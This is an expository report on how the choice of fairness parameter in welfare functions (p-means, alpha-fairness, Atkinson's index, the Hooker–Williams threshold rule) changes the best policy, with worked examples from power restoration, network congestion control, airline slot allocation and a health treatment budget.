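# How the Choice of Fairness Parameter Changes the Best Policy, and Why Decision-Makers Struggle to Choose It

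## What a fairness parameter is

Most public decisions help some people more than others. Ranking the options by calculation requires a rule that turns everyone's outcomes into one score, which economists call a welfare function. Many welfare functions contain an adjustable number, the fairness parameter, which sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. At one end of its range, the function adds up the outcomes regardless of who gets them, and at the other, it counts only the worst-off person or group. Economists use these functions to compare income distributions, and engineers use them to share out network capacity.

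*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) describes a natural disaster that brings down the power grid. Sending repair crews to the cities first reconnects the most households quickly, but rural areas may then wait a very long time. In an invented example, a city district and a rural district have equal populations. Plan A sends the crews to the city first, so in the first 48 hours the city district gets 40 hours of electricity and the rural district gets 10. Plan B splits the crews, and each district gets 22 hours. Plan A provides more hours in total (50 against 44), but Plan B provides far more to the district that comes off worst (22 against 10). Even with accurate figures, crisis managers can't determine which plan is best until someone decides how to combine the two districts' hours.

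A weaker test compares policies without combining the groups' outcomes. One policy Pareto-dominates another if at least one group does better under it and no group does worse. Policies that no other policy dominates are Pareto efficient, and together they make up the Pareto frontier. Switching from one of them to help one group always makes another worse off. A third plan with 38 and 9 hours drops out because Plan A does better in both districts, but Plans A and B both stay. The test rules out wasteful policies but settles little else. As an extreme case, *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) notes that giving everything to one person is Pareto efficient whenever that person always wants more. The frontier is also typically large, and *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra et al., 2025) adds that it gives decision-makers no clear guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs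 along it.

### The p-mean and alpha-fairness

A single family of averages covers the most common welfare functions. For positive outcomes $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and a parameter p no greater than 1, the p-mean is

$$M_p(u) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At p = 1, the p-mean is the plain average, or utilitarian welfare. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean $(u_1 u_2 \cdots u_N)^{1/N}$, called Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash. As p falls towards minus infinity, the p-mean approaches the smallest outcome, which is egalitarian welfare. Plan A scores 25 at p = 1, 20 at p = 0, 16 at p = −1 and 10 at the egalitarian limit. Plan B scores 22 throughout because both districts get the same. Plan A therefore scores higher under utilitarian welfare, but Plan B scores higher under Nash and egalitarian welfare. Kim and colleagues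 warn that in larger problems, small changes in p can sometimes lead to dramatically different policies.

Engineers and operations researchers usually write the same rankings in another form, alpha-fairness:

$$W_\alpha(u) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}$$

with the sum of the logarithms of the outcomes at alpha = 1. Setting alpha = 1 − p makes the two forms agree on every comparison, although the scores themselves differ. To get from one to the other, as in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026), drop the leading factor, average instead of adding, and take the root of order 1 − alpha. Utilitarian welfare is then alpha = 0, Nash welfare alpha = 1, and egalitarian welfare the limit as alpha grows without bound.

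The family entered economics through Tony Atkinson's 1970 paper "On the measurement of inequality". Atkinson looked for the income that, if everyone received it, an impartial judge would consider exactly as good as the actual distribution. With the welfare function he chose, that income is the p-mean of the actual incomes, and his index of inequality is the proportion by which it falls short of the ordinary average. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, stresses that Atkinson was new in making the value judgement explicit, as a number that Atkinson called inequality aversion and that corresponds to alpha. For the hours under Plan A, the index at alpha = 1 is 1 − 20/25, or 0.2, which means that a judge with that alpha would give up a fifth of the electricity to have the rest shared equally.

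Thirty years later, Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, arrived at alpha while working on how to share Internet links. Engineers already had two competing definitions of a fair allocation, one equivalent to Nash welfare and one to egalitarian welfare, and Mo and Walrand wanted a definition that included both. They discuss a network with two links and three connections, where connection 1 uses both links and the other two use one link each. Suppose each link has a capacity of 1. Egalitarian welfare gives every connection half a unit, for a total of 1.5. Reducing connection 1's share raises the total, because it frees capacity for both of the others. Nash welfare gives connection 1 a third of a unit and the others two thirds each, for a total of 1.67. Utilitarian welfare gives connection 1 nothing and the others one unit each, for a total of 2. For any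 alpha above zero, connection 1 gets $1/(1+2^{1/\alpha})$, which is 0.41 at alpha = 2. Mo and Walrand called the fair allocation for this network "a matter of controversy", and their definition reduces that controversy to the choice of alpha but does not specify which value to use.

### Alpha as an exchange rate

There is a fairly simple way to read a given alpha. An extra unit for someone at level $u_i$ raises the alpha-fairness score by about $u_i^{-\alpha}$, and a unit taken from someone at the higher level $u_j$ lowers it by about $u_j^{-\alpha}$. A one-unit gain to the worse-off person therefore offsets a loss of

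$$\left(\frac{u_j}{u_i}\right)^{\alpha}$$

units to the better-off one. Under Plan A the city has four times as many hours as the countryside. At alpha = 0, one more minute of rural electricity is worth one city minute. At alpha = 0.5 it is worth two, at alpha = 1 four, and at alpha = 2 sixteen. (The formula holds for small changes, hence minutes.)

Atkinson used the same idea in reverse. He imagined a "leaky bucket" that carries money from a richer person to a poorer one, and asked how much could leak out before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. In Creedy's example, the richer person has twice the income of the poorer. A judge with alpha = 1 would accept a leak of up to 50 cents from each dollar, while a judge with alpha = 0.2 would accept at most 13 cents.

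Expressing alpha as an exchange rate makes it much easier to discuss but does not supply a value. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, set out the exchange rate but concede that alpha has no apparent interpretation apart from its role in the welfare function. Choosing an exchange rate at one ratio also fixes the rate at all the others. Accepting sixteen city minutes for one rural minute at a ratio of four means choosing alpha = 2, which implies accepting ten thousand for one at a ratio of one hundred. People may well accept the first rate and reject the second.

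### Costs instead of benefits

Many policies produce something to minimise, such as travel time or hours without power. The matching family for costs $c_1, \dots, c_N$ consists of the L_q norms:

$$\|c\|_q = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad q \ge 1$$

Mathematicians usually call this parameter p as well, so this report uses q to distinguish the two. At q = 1 the norm is the total cost, and as q grows it approaches the largest single cost. Plan A leaves the districts without power for 8 and 38 hours, and Plan B for 26 hours each. Plan A has the lower total (46 against 52), but at q = 2 Plan B has the lower norm (36.8 against 38.8).

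The second family is needed because counting hours with power can rank plans differently from counting hours without it. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, shows that the two approaches are not equivalent in general, except at the utilitarian and egalitarian ends. In the power example, suppose every household has electricity again after two days, and the managers count hours over a full week rather than 48 hours. Plan A now gives 160 and 130 hours with power, and Plan B gives 142 and 142. Over 48 hours, Plan B had the higher Nash welfare, by 22 to 20. Over the week, Plan A has the higher, by 144.2 to 142, although the outages are unchanged. The L_q norm of the outages is the same whichever period the managers choose.

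Alpha-fairness is not defined for outcomes of zero or below. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) suggests a standard repair, which is to add a constant to everyone's utility where necessary. This repair has the same problem. The five extra days are such a constant (120 hours for each district), and adding them reversed the choice, so a value of alpha means little unless one also knows where zero is on the scale.

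### What the axioms settle

Why this family and not some other formula? The usual defence starts from a list of conditions, or axioms, that any reasonable welfare function ought to meet. Cousins gives the standard five:

- Monotonicity: the score rises if someone gains and nobody loses.
- Symmetry: swapping two people's outcomes leaves the score unchanged.
- Continuity: tiny changes in outcomes cannot make the ranking jump.
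- Independence of unconcerned agents: people who fare the same under two policies have no influence on which of them ranks higher.
- Independence of common scale: the ranking survives a change of units that applies to everyone, such as hours to minutes.

In outline, the first four conditions allow the score to be written as a sum of the same function of each person's level, or as an increasing function of that sum. The exchange rate between two people then depends only on their two levels. If units are irrelevant, it can depend only on the ratio between those levels. The rate for a ratio of four must also equal the rate for a ratio of two, applied twice. Only a power of the ratio satisfies this, so the rate is $(u_j/u_i)^\alpha$, with the exponent left free.

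Cousins adds two conditions that fix the score as well as the ranking: doubling every outcome must double the score, and a population in which everyone has an outcome of 1 must score 1. This leaves only the p-means. The Pigou–Dalton principle further requires that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person that shrinks the gap between them not lower welfare, which forces p to be at most 1. The mirror-image principle for costs forces q to be at least 1. The full list of standard conditions therefore excludes rules that favour the better-off but allows every alpha from zero upwards.

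Kim and colleagues describe the p-means as the only welfare functions that satisfy several key axioms, which is right as long as one accepts all of the axioms. The egalitarian minimum, which belongs to the family only as a limit, fails the axiom that people who fare the same under two outcomes should not affect how those outcomes are ranked. In an example from Endriss, the outcomes (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) tie because the worst-off person has 1 in both. If that person instead has 11 in both, the first outcome ranks higher because its lowest value is 7 rather than 3.

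A planner who drops one of the axioms can use other families of welfare functions. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) covers two of these besides the power means. Gini functions weight people by their rank, and Kolm functions respond to absolute gaps rather than ratios. Both families also range from egalitarian to utilitarian welfare, so a planner who switches to one of them still has to choose a parameter or a list of weights.

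Adding axioms can also narrow alpha to a single value. Endriss reports two such results, both based on requirements about how utility is measured. Nash welfare is the only option if the ranking must stay the same when each person's utility has its own unit, and the utilitarian sum is the only option if the ranking must stay the same when each person's utility has its own zero. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) states more generally that the admissible form of the welfare function depends on how far utilities are comparable between people. Anyone who picks alpha this way is deciding what can be compared, and the degree of concern for the worse-off follows as a by-product.

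### The bargaining case for alpha = 1

Setting alpha = 1, which means maximising the product of utilities, has the longest line of arguments behind it. Nash derived this rule in 1950 from axioms about how two rational people would settle a bargain. John Harsanyi, Ariel Rubinstein and Ken Binmore later showed that certain step-by-step bargaining procedures lead rational parties to the same outcome, or arbitrarily close to it. If fair terms are those that rational people would agree on, this looks like a reason to choose alpha = 1.

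Chen and Hooker doubt that it is enough, partly because Nash's proof assumes that the ranking stays the same when each person's utility is stretched or shifted separately. This assumption arguably rules out comparing one person's level of utility with another's, and it is hard to see how one could assess fairness without such comparisons.

They also object to the starting point. The Nash solution maximises the product of the bargainers' gains over their fallbacks, meaning what each would get if the talks failed. Suppose two people are dividing 100 units. If both would get nothing without a deal, they split the units 50–50. If one would get 40 without a deal and the other nothing, the product is largest when the first gets 70 and the second gets 30. An unfair starting point therefore carries over into the result, even if the bargaining is perfectly rational. This objection seems more damaging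 than the first for public policy, where the worse-off group often has the poorest fallback.

Chen and Hooker's third complaint applies to alpha = 1 and everything above it. Nash welfare (alpha = 1) ranks (10, 10) level with (1, 100) and with (0.1, 1000), so a rich enough second person can make up for almost any deprivation of the first. At alpha = 2, the poorer person's level must be above 5 in any tie with (10, 10), but the richer person's level still has no ceiling. They note that the anomaly disappears when alpha is below 1, but this is hardly a point in favour of low values. At alpha = 0.5 the function ranks (0, 41) above (10, 10), which is surely worse for the person with nothing.

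### Income, health and utility

So far, u has stood for hours, incomes and transmission rates. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) allows it to be the quantity of a resource, a financial benefit or, in health applications, quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how healthy they are). The formula works with any of these, but the value of alpha does not carry over from one to another.

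The economist Hugh Dalton proposed an index that compares average utility with the utility of the average income. Atkinson's later index makes no explicit reference to a utility function, as Sattinger (2019) observes, and Creedy cautions that its welfare function evaluates incomes and does not aggregate anyone's utility. The distinction between income and utility matters because an extra dollar usually raises a rich person's utility less than a poor person's. Suppose utility is the square root of income. A strict utilitarian, with alpha = 0 for utility, maximises the sum of the square roots of incomes, which is alpha = 0.5 for income. If utility is the logarithm of income, the same utilitarian has alpha = 1 for income. So an official who reports an alpha of 1 for income may have no special concern for people with low utility.

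Health differs from income in the ratios between groups as well as in its unit, which is one reason to apply the alphas from surveys of the English public about health only to health. Suppose someone wants a small gain to the worse-off group to count twice as much as the same gain to the better-off group. If the two groups can expect 60 and 80 healthy years, alpha must be about 2.4. If they earn 10,000 and 100,000 dollars, it must be about 0.3. Using 2.4 for these incomes would make a dollar for the poorer group count about 250 times as much as a dollar for the richer one.

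## Two small examples: how the best policy changes with the parameter

Take two groups of equal size and three policies. Policy A gives the first group 16 units of some benefit and the second group 1. Policy B gives them 9 and 4, and policy C gives both groups 5. No policy dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. These are their p-means (Example 1):

| Policy | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | p = −3 | p → −∞ |
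|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (16, 1) | 8.5 | 6.25 | 4 | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1 |
| B = (9, 4) | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6 | 5.54 | 4.90 | 4 |
| C = (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A and B tie when $16^p + 1^p = 9^p + 4^p$. At p = 0.5 the powers are square roots, and both sides equal 5. (p = 0 also satisfies the equation, but only because every power is then 1.) B and C tie when $9^p + 4^p = 2 \cdot 5^p$, at about p = −2.59. So A is best above p = 0.5, B between −2.59 and 0.5, and C below −2.59. On the alpha scale, the two switching values are 0.5 and about 3.59.

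### The score is continuous, the policy is not

At p = 0.5, the welfare function gives A and B the same score. An official using p = 0.51 picks A, with a score of 6.30, and a colleague using p = 0.49 picks B, with a score of 6.24. Their scores differ by less than 1%, but the worse-off group gets 1 unit under A and 4 under B.

Each policy's score changes smoothly with p, and the best score at each p is the highest of the three curves. Where a different curve becomes the highest, the best score has a kink but no gap, and the best policy switches from one policy to another.

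A small error in p therefore lowers the score only slightly by the official's own standard. Picking B at p = 0.51 gives a score about 0.7% below the best. Portfolios are possible for this reason: a short list of policies can score close to the best at every parameter value, as with the pharmacies in Mississippi. For the learned policies behind health calls to mothers in India, a bound on how fast scores change makes a portfolio possible in the same way. Larger errors lower the score much more. If the official holds p = 0 but picks A, the score is 4 instead of 6, and at p = −1 the same choice scores 1.88 instead of 5.54.

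The jump is harmless for a person who knows their p is exactly 0.5, because they have no reason to prefer either policy. But a committee that can only place its p somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 may fall 12% short of the best score if it picks B, and 14% short if it picks A. The committee can't use the welfare function to settle the choice, which makes a difference of three units to the worse-off group.

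Switching values also depend on which policies are available. Without B, the official would switch directly from A to C at about p = 0.24. This would raise the second group's outcome from 1 to 5 and reduce the total from 17 to 10.

### Adding 2 to every outcome

Suppose each group already has 2 units from another source, and the analyst counts them. The groups' totals under the three policies become (18, 3), (11, 6) and (7, 7). The first switching value falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, and the second falls from −2.59 to about −3.92. An official with p = 0.4 picks B if the extra units are left out and A if they are counted, although each policy still gives the groups the same amounts.

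This happens because p-means respond to ratios, as with the five extra days of electricity. Under A, the first group had 16 times as much as the second, but adding the constant reduces this to 6 times as much. At alpha = 0.5, one more unit for the second group now offsets a loss of only about 2.4 units to the first, down from 4, so it takes a higher alpha to justify the same sacrifice.

Kolm functions avoid this problem. As *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* notes, adding a constant to everyone's outcome adds the same constant to the Kolm score, so the ranking doesn't change. A planner who switches to a Kolm function can therefore put zero anywhere, but has to be careful about the unit, because doubling every outcome halves each value of the Kolm parameter at which the best policy changes.

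Zero also causes trouble in practice. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Optical Networks under Tidal Traffic*, Panayiotou and Ellinas (2020) use alpha-fairness to assign blocks of frequencies to connections on a fibre-optic network. Some connections may get nothing, so they replace the zero with a small positive number, which they require only to be well below the smallest real allocation. At alpha = 2, a connection at level u contributes −1/u to the score, so a blocked connection subtracts 100 points if the stand-in is 0.01 and 1,000 if it is 0.001. With enough connections competing, the stand-in can affect how far the network operator will reduce other connections' allocations to avoid blocking one.

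### Dividing one resource

In Example 2 the official has one unit of a resource to divide between two groups, in any proportion. The first group gets 4 units of benefit from each unit of the resource, and the second group gets 1. If the first group receives a share $x$, the outcomes are $u_1 = 4x$ and $u_2 = 1 - x$.

Moving a little of the resource from the first group to the second costs the first group 4 units of benefit for every unit the second gains. At the best division, this must equal the exchange rate that the official's alpha implies. Otherwise a small transfer in one direction or the other would raise the score. Hence

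$$\left(\frac{u_1}{u_2}\right)^{\alpha} = 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{u_1}{u_2} = 4^{1/\alpha}$$

Together with $u_1/4 + u_2 = 1$, this gives the outcomes:

| alpha | First group | Second group | Total | First group's share of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 33% |
| → ∞ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 20% |

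In this example, the best policy changes continuously with alpha. The total falls by 0.9 between alpha = 0.5 and alpha = 1, and by another 0.9 over the entire range above 1. The change is fastest just below alpha = 0.5. At alpha = 0.2, the less productive group still gets less than half a percent of the resource. At alpha = 1, which is Nash welfare, the two groups get equal shares whatever their productivities. Above alpha = 1, the less productive group gets the larger share.

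Very high values of alpha all give nearly the same outcomes. Marašević, Stein and Zussman prove this in *A Fast Distributed Stateless Algorithm for α-Fair Packing Problems* (2015) for any problem in which the outcomes face linear limits, as they do here. Above a certain alpha, every party's outcome is within a chosen percentage of its egalitarian outcome. For Example 2 and a margin of 10%, their formula gives an alpha of about 21, though direct calculation shows that 11.5 is enough. They also find a range just above zero in which a utilitarian solution scores almost as well as the alpha-fair one. An official whose alpha lies in one of these ranges doesn't need to know it precisely.

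### When the best policy jumps

The two examples behave differently because Example 2 offers every blend of any two allocations, which makes its set of allocations convex, while Example 1 offers no blends. For any alpha above zero, a blend of two different, equally good allocations scores higher than either, so two allocations in a convex set can't tie for best. The best allocation can jump only where there is such a tie, so it doesn't jump in Example 2. *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control* (Wang, 2005) applies this property to networks, where the best transmission rates vary continuously with alpha, with kinks where a link's capacity limit starts or stops binding.

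*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) points out that lotteries can make a set of separate options convex, provided that the official judges policies by each group's expected outcome. In Example 1, an official who could draw lots between the policies would choose A up to an alpha of about 0.31. The odds would then shift steadily towards B, which would be chosen with certainty from 1.04 to 1.71. Above 1.71, the odds would shift towards C, but C would never be certain. The lottery removes the jumps only from the expected outcomes. After the draw, the second group still has either 1 unit or 4, and if it gets 1, it may not accept that the chance of getting 4 made up for it.

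The best allocation can also jump when the options form a continuous range. If the frontier bends inwards, blends of two good allocations are infeasible, and the best allocation can jump from one side of the dent to the other. Bertsimas and colleagues mention wireless networks with severe interference as a practical source of non-convex sets.

Flat stretches of a frontier make the best policy jump only at alpha = 0, where only the total counts. If both groups in Example 2 had a productivity of 1, every division would give the same total, and a utilitarian could give everything to either group. For any alpha above zero, however small, the equal division would be best. When the frontier is almost flat, the best policy changes continuously but very fast. With productivities of 1.1 and 1, a utilitarian gives the second group nothing. At alpha = 0.1, the first group gets only 2.6 times as much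 as the second, and at alpha = 0.5 only 1.2 times as much.

Airline schedules show the same pattern. In bad weather, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to reassign take-off and landing slots, and it does so largely in the order of the original schedule. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, recomputed the schedules of four airlines, with about 4,000 flights a day at 54 airports, and counted how many minutes of delay each airline would save compared with the existing rule. These are the savings for 13 May 2005:

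| Minutes saved | alpha = 0 | alpha = 0.5 | alpha = 2 | alpha → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 | 0 | 802.5 | 930 | 967.5 |
| Airline 2 | 990 | 862.5 | 945 | 967.5 |
| Airline 3 | 990 | 862.5 | 945 | 967.5 |
| Airline 4 | 2,250 | 1,492.5 | 1,087.5 | 967.5 |
| Total | 4,230 | 4,020 | 3,907.5 | 3,870 |

Moving from alpha = 0 to alpha = 0.5 reduces the total by 5% and raises Airline 1's benefit from zero to more than 800 minutes. Looking only at the total would therefore miss how much the choice of alpha matters to Airline 1.

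The best policy can also jump when the facts change but the values stay the same. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) examines how to allocate scarce ventilators, using a welfare function that depends on the average outcome and the worst outcome. Either the most efficient policy or the one that puts the worst-off first is always best, so no compromise between them beats both. Putting the worst-off first is best as long as the proportion of vulnerable patients is below a threshold, which rises with the supply of ventilators. A hospital near the threshold might therefore have to switch policies after a small change in its mix of patients.

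### The price of fairness

In Example 2, an official with alpha = 1 accepts a total of 2.5 when 4 was possible. Bertsimas and colleagues call the proportional loss the price of fairness:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{highest possible total} - \text{total at the chosen alpha}}{\text{highest possible total}}$$

In Example 2, the price of fairness is 15% at alpha = 0.5, 37.5% at alpha = 1, 50% at alpha = 2, and 60% at the egalitarian limit.

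In 2011, Bertsimas and colleagues worked out how high the price can go for n parties under two assumptions. The set of possible outcomes must be convex (as well as closed and bounded), and the highest outcome that each party could reach on its own must be the same for all. The price is then at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n} \ \text{ for Nash welfare}, \qquad 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \ \text{ for egalitarian welfare}$$

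For two parties, the Nash bound is 8.6% and the egalitarian bound is 11.1%. For five parties, they are 30.6% and 44.4%, and both approach 100% as the number of parties grows. The egalitarian bound is exact for every n. Bertsimas and colleagues showed that the Nash bound is exact when n is a square number, and *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) gives exact figures for all other n.

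Their 2012 paper extends the analysis to every alpha. In the worst case, the fraction of the total that remains shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ as the number of parties $n$ grows, so the worst-case price of fairness rises with alpha. The paper also defines the price of efficiency as the worst-off party's proportional loss compared with the egalitarian allocation. In the worst case, this loss falls as alpha rises.

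Example 2 loses 37.5% at alpha = 1, well above the 8.6% limit for two parties. That limit doesn't apply because the example breaks the second assumption, since the first group could reach 4 and the second only 1. When the highest outcomes are in this ratio, the more general 2012 bound allows losses of up to 15%, 37.5% and 50% at alpha = 0.5, 1 and 2. Example 2 has exactly these losses, so it is a worst case for two parties with this ratio.

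Bertsimas and colleagues defend the assumption of equal maxima by saying that analysts commonly rescale utilities so that each party's maximum is 1. But rescaling is a substantial decision. If the official in Example 2 measures each group's outcome as a fraction of its own maximum, the equal division of the resource is best for every alpha above zero, and the price of fairness is zero. In the original units, the total still falls from 4 to 2.5. The low figures for two parties are therefore reassuring only to someone who accepts that half of one group's maximum is worth as much as half of the other's.

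Without convexity, there is no useful limit on how much of the total can be lost. Suppose an official can either give a whole resource to one of two people, who gets 1 while the other gets 0, or split it, which leaves each with 0.01. Maximizing egalitarian welfare means choosing the split, which loses 98% of the total.

Bertsimas and colleagues argue that these bounds can help a manager choose alpha. With four parties, they say, the manager should consider only values between roughly 0.5 and 2, or one of the two extremes. Above 2, raising alpha further barely lowers the worst-case total, so the manager might as well be egalitarian. Below 0.5, accepting a little more inequality greatly raises the worst-case total, so the manager might as well be utilitarian. This advice suits problems like Example 2 but not Example 1, which is not convex. There, the best policy switches from B to C at an alpha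 of about 3.59, and moving from alpha = 2 to the egalitarian limit cuts the total from 13 to 10.

Worst-case bounds can also greatly overstate the loss. A manager willing to lose at most 20% of the total would choose an alpha of about 0.5 based on the bounds for four parties. On the airline data, that alpha reduced the total by only 5%, and even the egalitarian schedule would have reduced it by less than 9%. But when the analysts weighted delays by the number of passengers, the egalitarian schedule for the same day reduced the total by 31%.

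Bertsimas and colleagues accept that their method is conservative, but they prefer it to a trade-off curve based on past data because the airlines would fight over which days to include, and because past data may be of little use in an unprecedented storm. Their argument is good for a regulator who must set one rule for competing companies and many future days, but weaker for an agency that faces a single decision and can calculate the outcomes of its actual options.

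### When a higher alpha raises the total

The worst-case price of fairness rises with alpha, but the actual price in a given problem need not. Network engineers long suspected that a higher alpha always means less total traffic. Total traffic does fall as alpha rises in Mo and Walrand's network with two equal links and in longer lines of the same kind, and Wang reviews several other examples from the literature that suggested the same pattern.

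Tang, Wang and Low (2006), in *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control*, disproved the conjecture. They derived the exact condition under which it holds and constructed a network where raising alpha increases total traffic, so that egalitarian welfare can carry more than Nash welfare. (The utilitarian total is the highest possible by definition, so the increase has to occur between two values of alpha above zero.)

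This can happen with only three groups, as policies X = (2, 2, 20) and Y = (1, 8, 12) show. At alpha = 0, X is best because its total is 24 and Y's is 21. At alpha = 1, Y is best because its product is 96 and X's is 80. At alpha = 2, X is best again because its worst-off group gets 2 instead of 1. Raising alpha from 1 to 2 therefore increases the total from 21 to 24. This happens because the policy that is better for the worst-off group is also better for the richest group, at the expense of the middle group.

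The same thing happens if the official can blend X and Y by drawing lots. The expected total is 24 at alpha = 0, about 22.5 at alpha = 1 and about 23.0 at alpha = 2, and it rises back towards 24 as alpha grows further. This can't happen with only two groups, because the ranking of two policies then reverses at most once as alpha rises, and the policy preferred at higher values never has the larger total.

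The result matters for networks because the protocols they already use correspond to particular values of alpha. Wang matches the Internet protocol TCP Reno to alpha = 2, and its alternatives Vegas and FAST to alpha = 1. Reno is the fairest of the three by the usual reading of alpha, but whether it carries less total traffic depends on the network's layout.

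## Health treatments and emergency shelters: a threshold between equity and efficiency

Alpha sets the rate at which efficiency is traded for equity, and few officials have such a rate in mind. Hooker and Williams (2012), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, proposed a cut-off instead. Their rule puts the worst-off first until this reduces the others' benefits too much, and then maximises total benefit. The parameter Δ (Delta), measured in the same units as the benefits, sets the point where the rule switches.

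For two people, the score is

$$W(u_1,u_2)=\begin{cases}2\min\{u_1,u_2\}+\Delta & \text{if } |u_1-u_2|\le\Delta\\ u_1+u_2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The extra Δ in the first line keeps the score from jumping where the two lines meet. In the power-cut example, Plan A gave the two districts 40 and 10 hours of electricity, and Plan B gave each 22. Plan B scores 44 + Δ, and Plan A scores 50 as long as Δ is at most 30. The switching value is therefore 6, which is how many fewer hours Plan B provides in total than Plan A.

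Δ is therefore both the largest gap at which the worse-off person takes priority and the most total benefit an official would give up to replace a wider gap with an equal split. Someone might well accept 20 hours for the first but not for the second.

Hooker and Williams compared Δ with the weight in a simpler rule, which adds a multiple of the worst-off person's outcome to the total. They saw no clear way to justify or interpret any particular multiple, whereas Δ is a level of inequality that people can picture. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Welfare-based Fairness through Optimization*, make the same case against alpha, arguing that Δ defines who is disadvantaged. Δ also avoids the trouble with zero because the rule depends only on gaps between outcomes, so adding a constant to everyone's outcome doesn't change the ranking, and negative outcomes cause no difficulty.

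With n people, the function becomes

$$W(u)=(n-1)\Delta+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{u_i-\Delta,\;u_{\min}\}$$

Everyone within Δ of the lowest outcome is treated as if they had that outcome. An extra unit for the worst-off person therefore counts once for each person in this range, while an extra unit for anyone above the range counts only once. If five people are in the range, the worst-off person has a weight of 5, and if 500 are, the weight is 500. Δ determines who counts as disadvantaged, but how much priority they get depends on how many people are in the range.

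### A health budget of £3 million

Hooker and Williams tested the rule on 33 groups of patients, about 890 people. Each group has one possible treatment, and either everyone in the group gets it or nobody does. Treating everyone would cost about £4.3 million, but the budget is £3 million. The costs and health gains come from published British estimates, but the patients' prospects without treatment are illustrative. Hooker and Williams warn against reading the results as policy advice.

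The main conflict is between heart bypass surgery and kidney dialysis. Bypass surgery costs £3,000 per patient, and the 525 candidates can expect between 3.25 and 5.75 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) without it. Dialysis costs between £5,000 and £111,000 per patient, and the 39 candidates can expect only 0.3 to 1.2 QALYs without it. The table shows how many groups get each treatment. All three pacemaker groups get pacemakers at every Δ.

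| Δ (QALYs) | Hip (of 3) | Heart valve (of 3) | Bypass (of 9) | Heart transplant (of 1) | Kidney transplant (of 2) | Dialysis (of 12) | Average QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3.3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7.54 |
| 3.4–4.0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7.54 |
| 4.0–4.4 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7.51 |
| 4.5–5.01 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7.43 |
| 5.02–5.55 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7.36 |
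| 5.56–5.58 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7.36 |
| 5.59 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7.20 |
| 5.60–13.1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 7.06 |
| 13.2–14.2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 7.03 |
| 14.3–15.4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 7.13 |
| 15.5 and up | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 7.19 |

Several groups lose their treatment and get it back as Δ rises. One kidney transplant group loses treatment at about 4.0 and regains it at 5.60. The heart transplant patients lose and regain treatment twice.

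The biggest change comes when Δ rises from 5.59 to 5.60, a difference of less than four days in full health. The number of patients who get bypass surgery falls from 465 to 110, and the number who get dialysis rises from 14 to 33. Hooker and Williams attribute the general shift towards dialysis to those patients' poor prospects without it. The published data suggest a different explanation for this jump. Every bypass group reaches exactly 6.0 QALYs with surgery, and the worst-off patients, who would live less than a year on dialysis, reach 0.4 with treatment. Once Δ is 5.60, all the bypass patients are within Δ of the worst-off with or without surgery, so operating on them adds nothing to the score.

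But the six dialysis groups that gain funding at 5.60 add nothing to the score either, because they reach at most 5.6 QALYs. The package for 5.59 scores just as well at 5.60 and at every higher Δ, and it has a higher average than the packages for 5.60 to 15.4. The rule therefore ranks the two packages equally, and 415 bypass patients lose their surgery while 60 others gain it only because of how the software broke the tie. Chen and Hooker report that the original experiment broke ties in favour of total benefit, but the published packages don't fit that description.

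The package for 5.59 is also odd. It drops surgery for 60 patients with severe angina and left main artery disease, who would gain 2.75 QALYs each, but keeps it for 60 patients with mild angina, who would gain 0.25 each. Both groups end up at 6.0, which is 0.01 above the cut-off, so the rule gives their operations equal value.

Hooker and Williams note that the solution is most sensitive to Δ when Δ is between 5 and 6. They suggest that a politically acceptable compromise may lie in this range, because that is where the largest number of interest groups are close to the line between approving and disapproving of Δ. The sensitivity seems a better reason to avoid the range, since two officials whose choices of Δ differ by a hundredth of a QALY can end up with different treatment packages, and neither could explain the difference to a patient.

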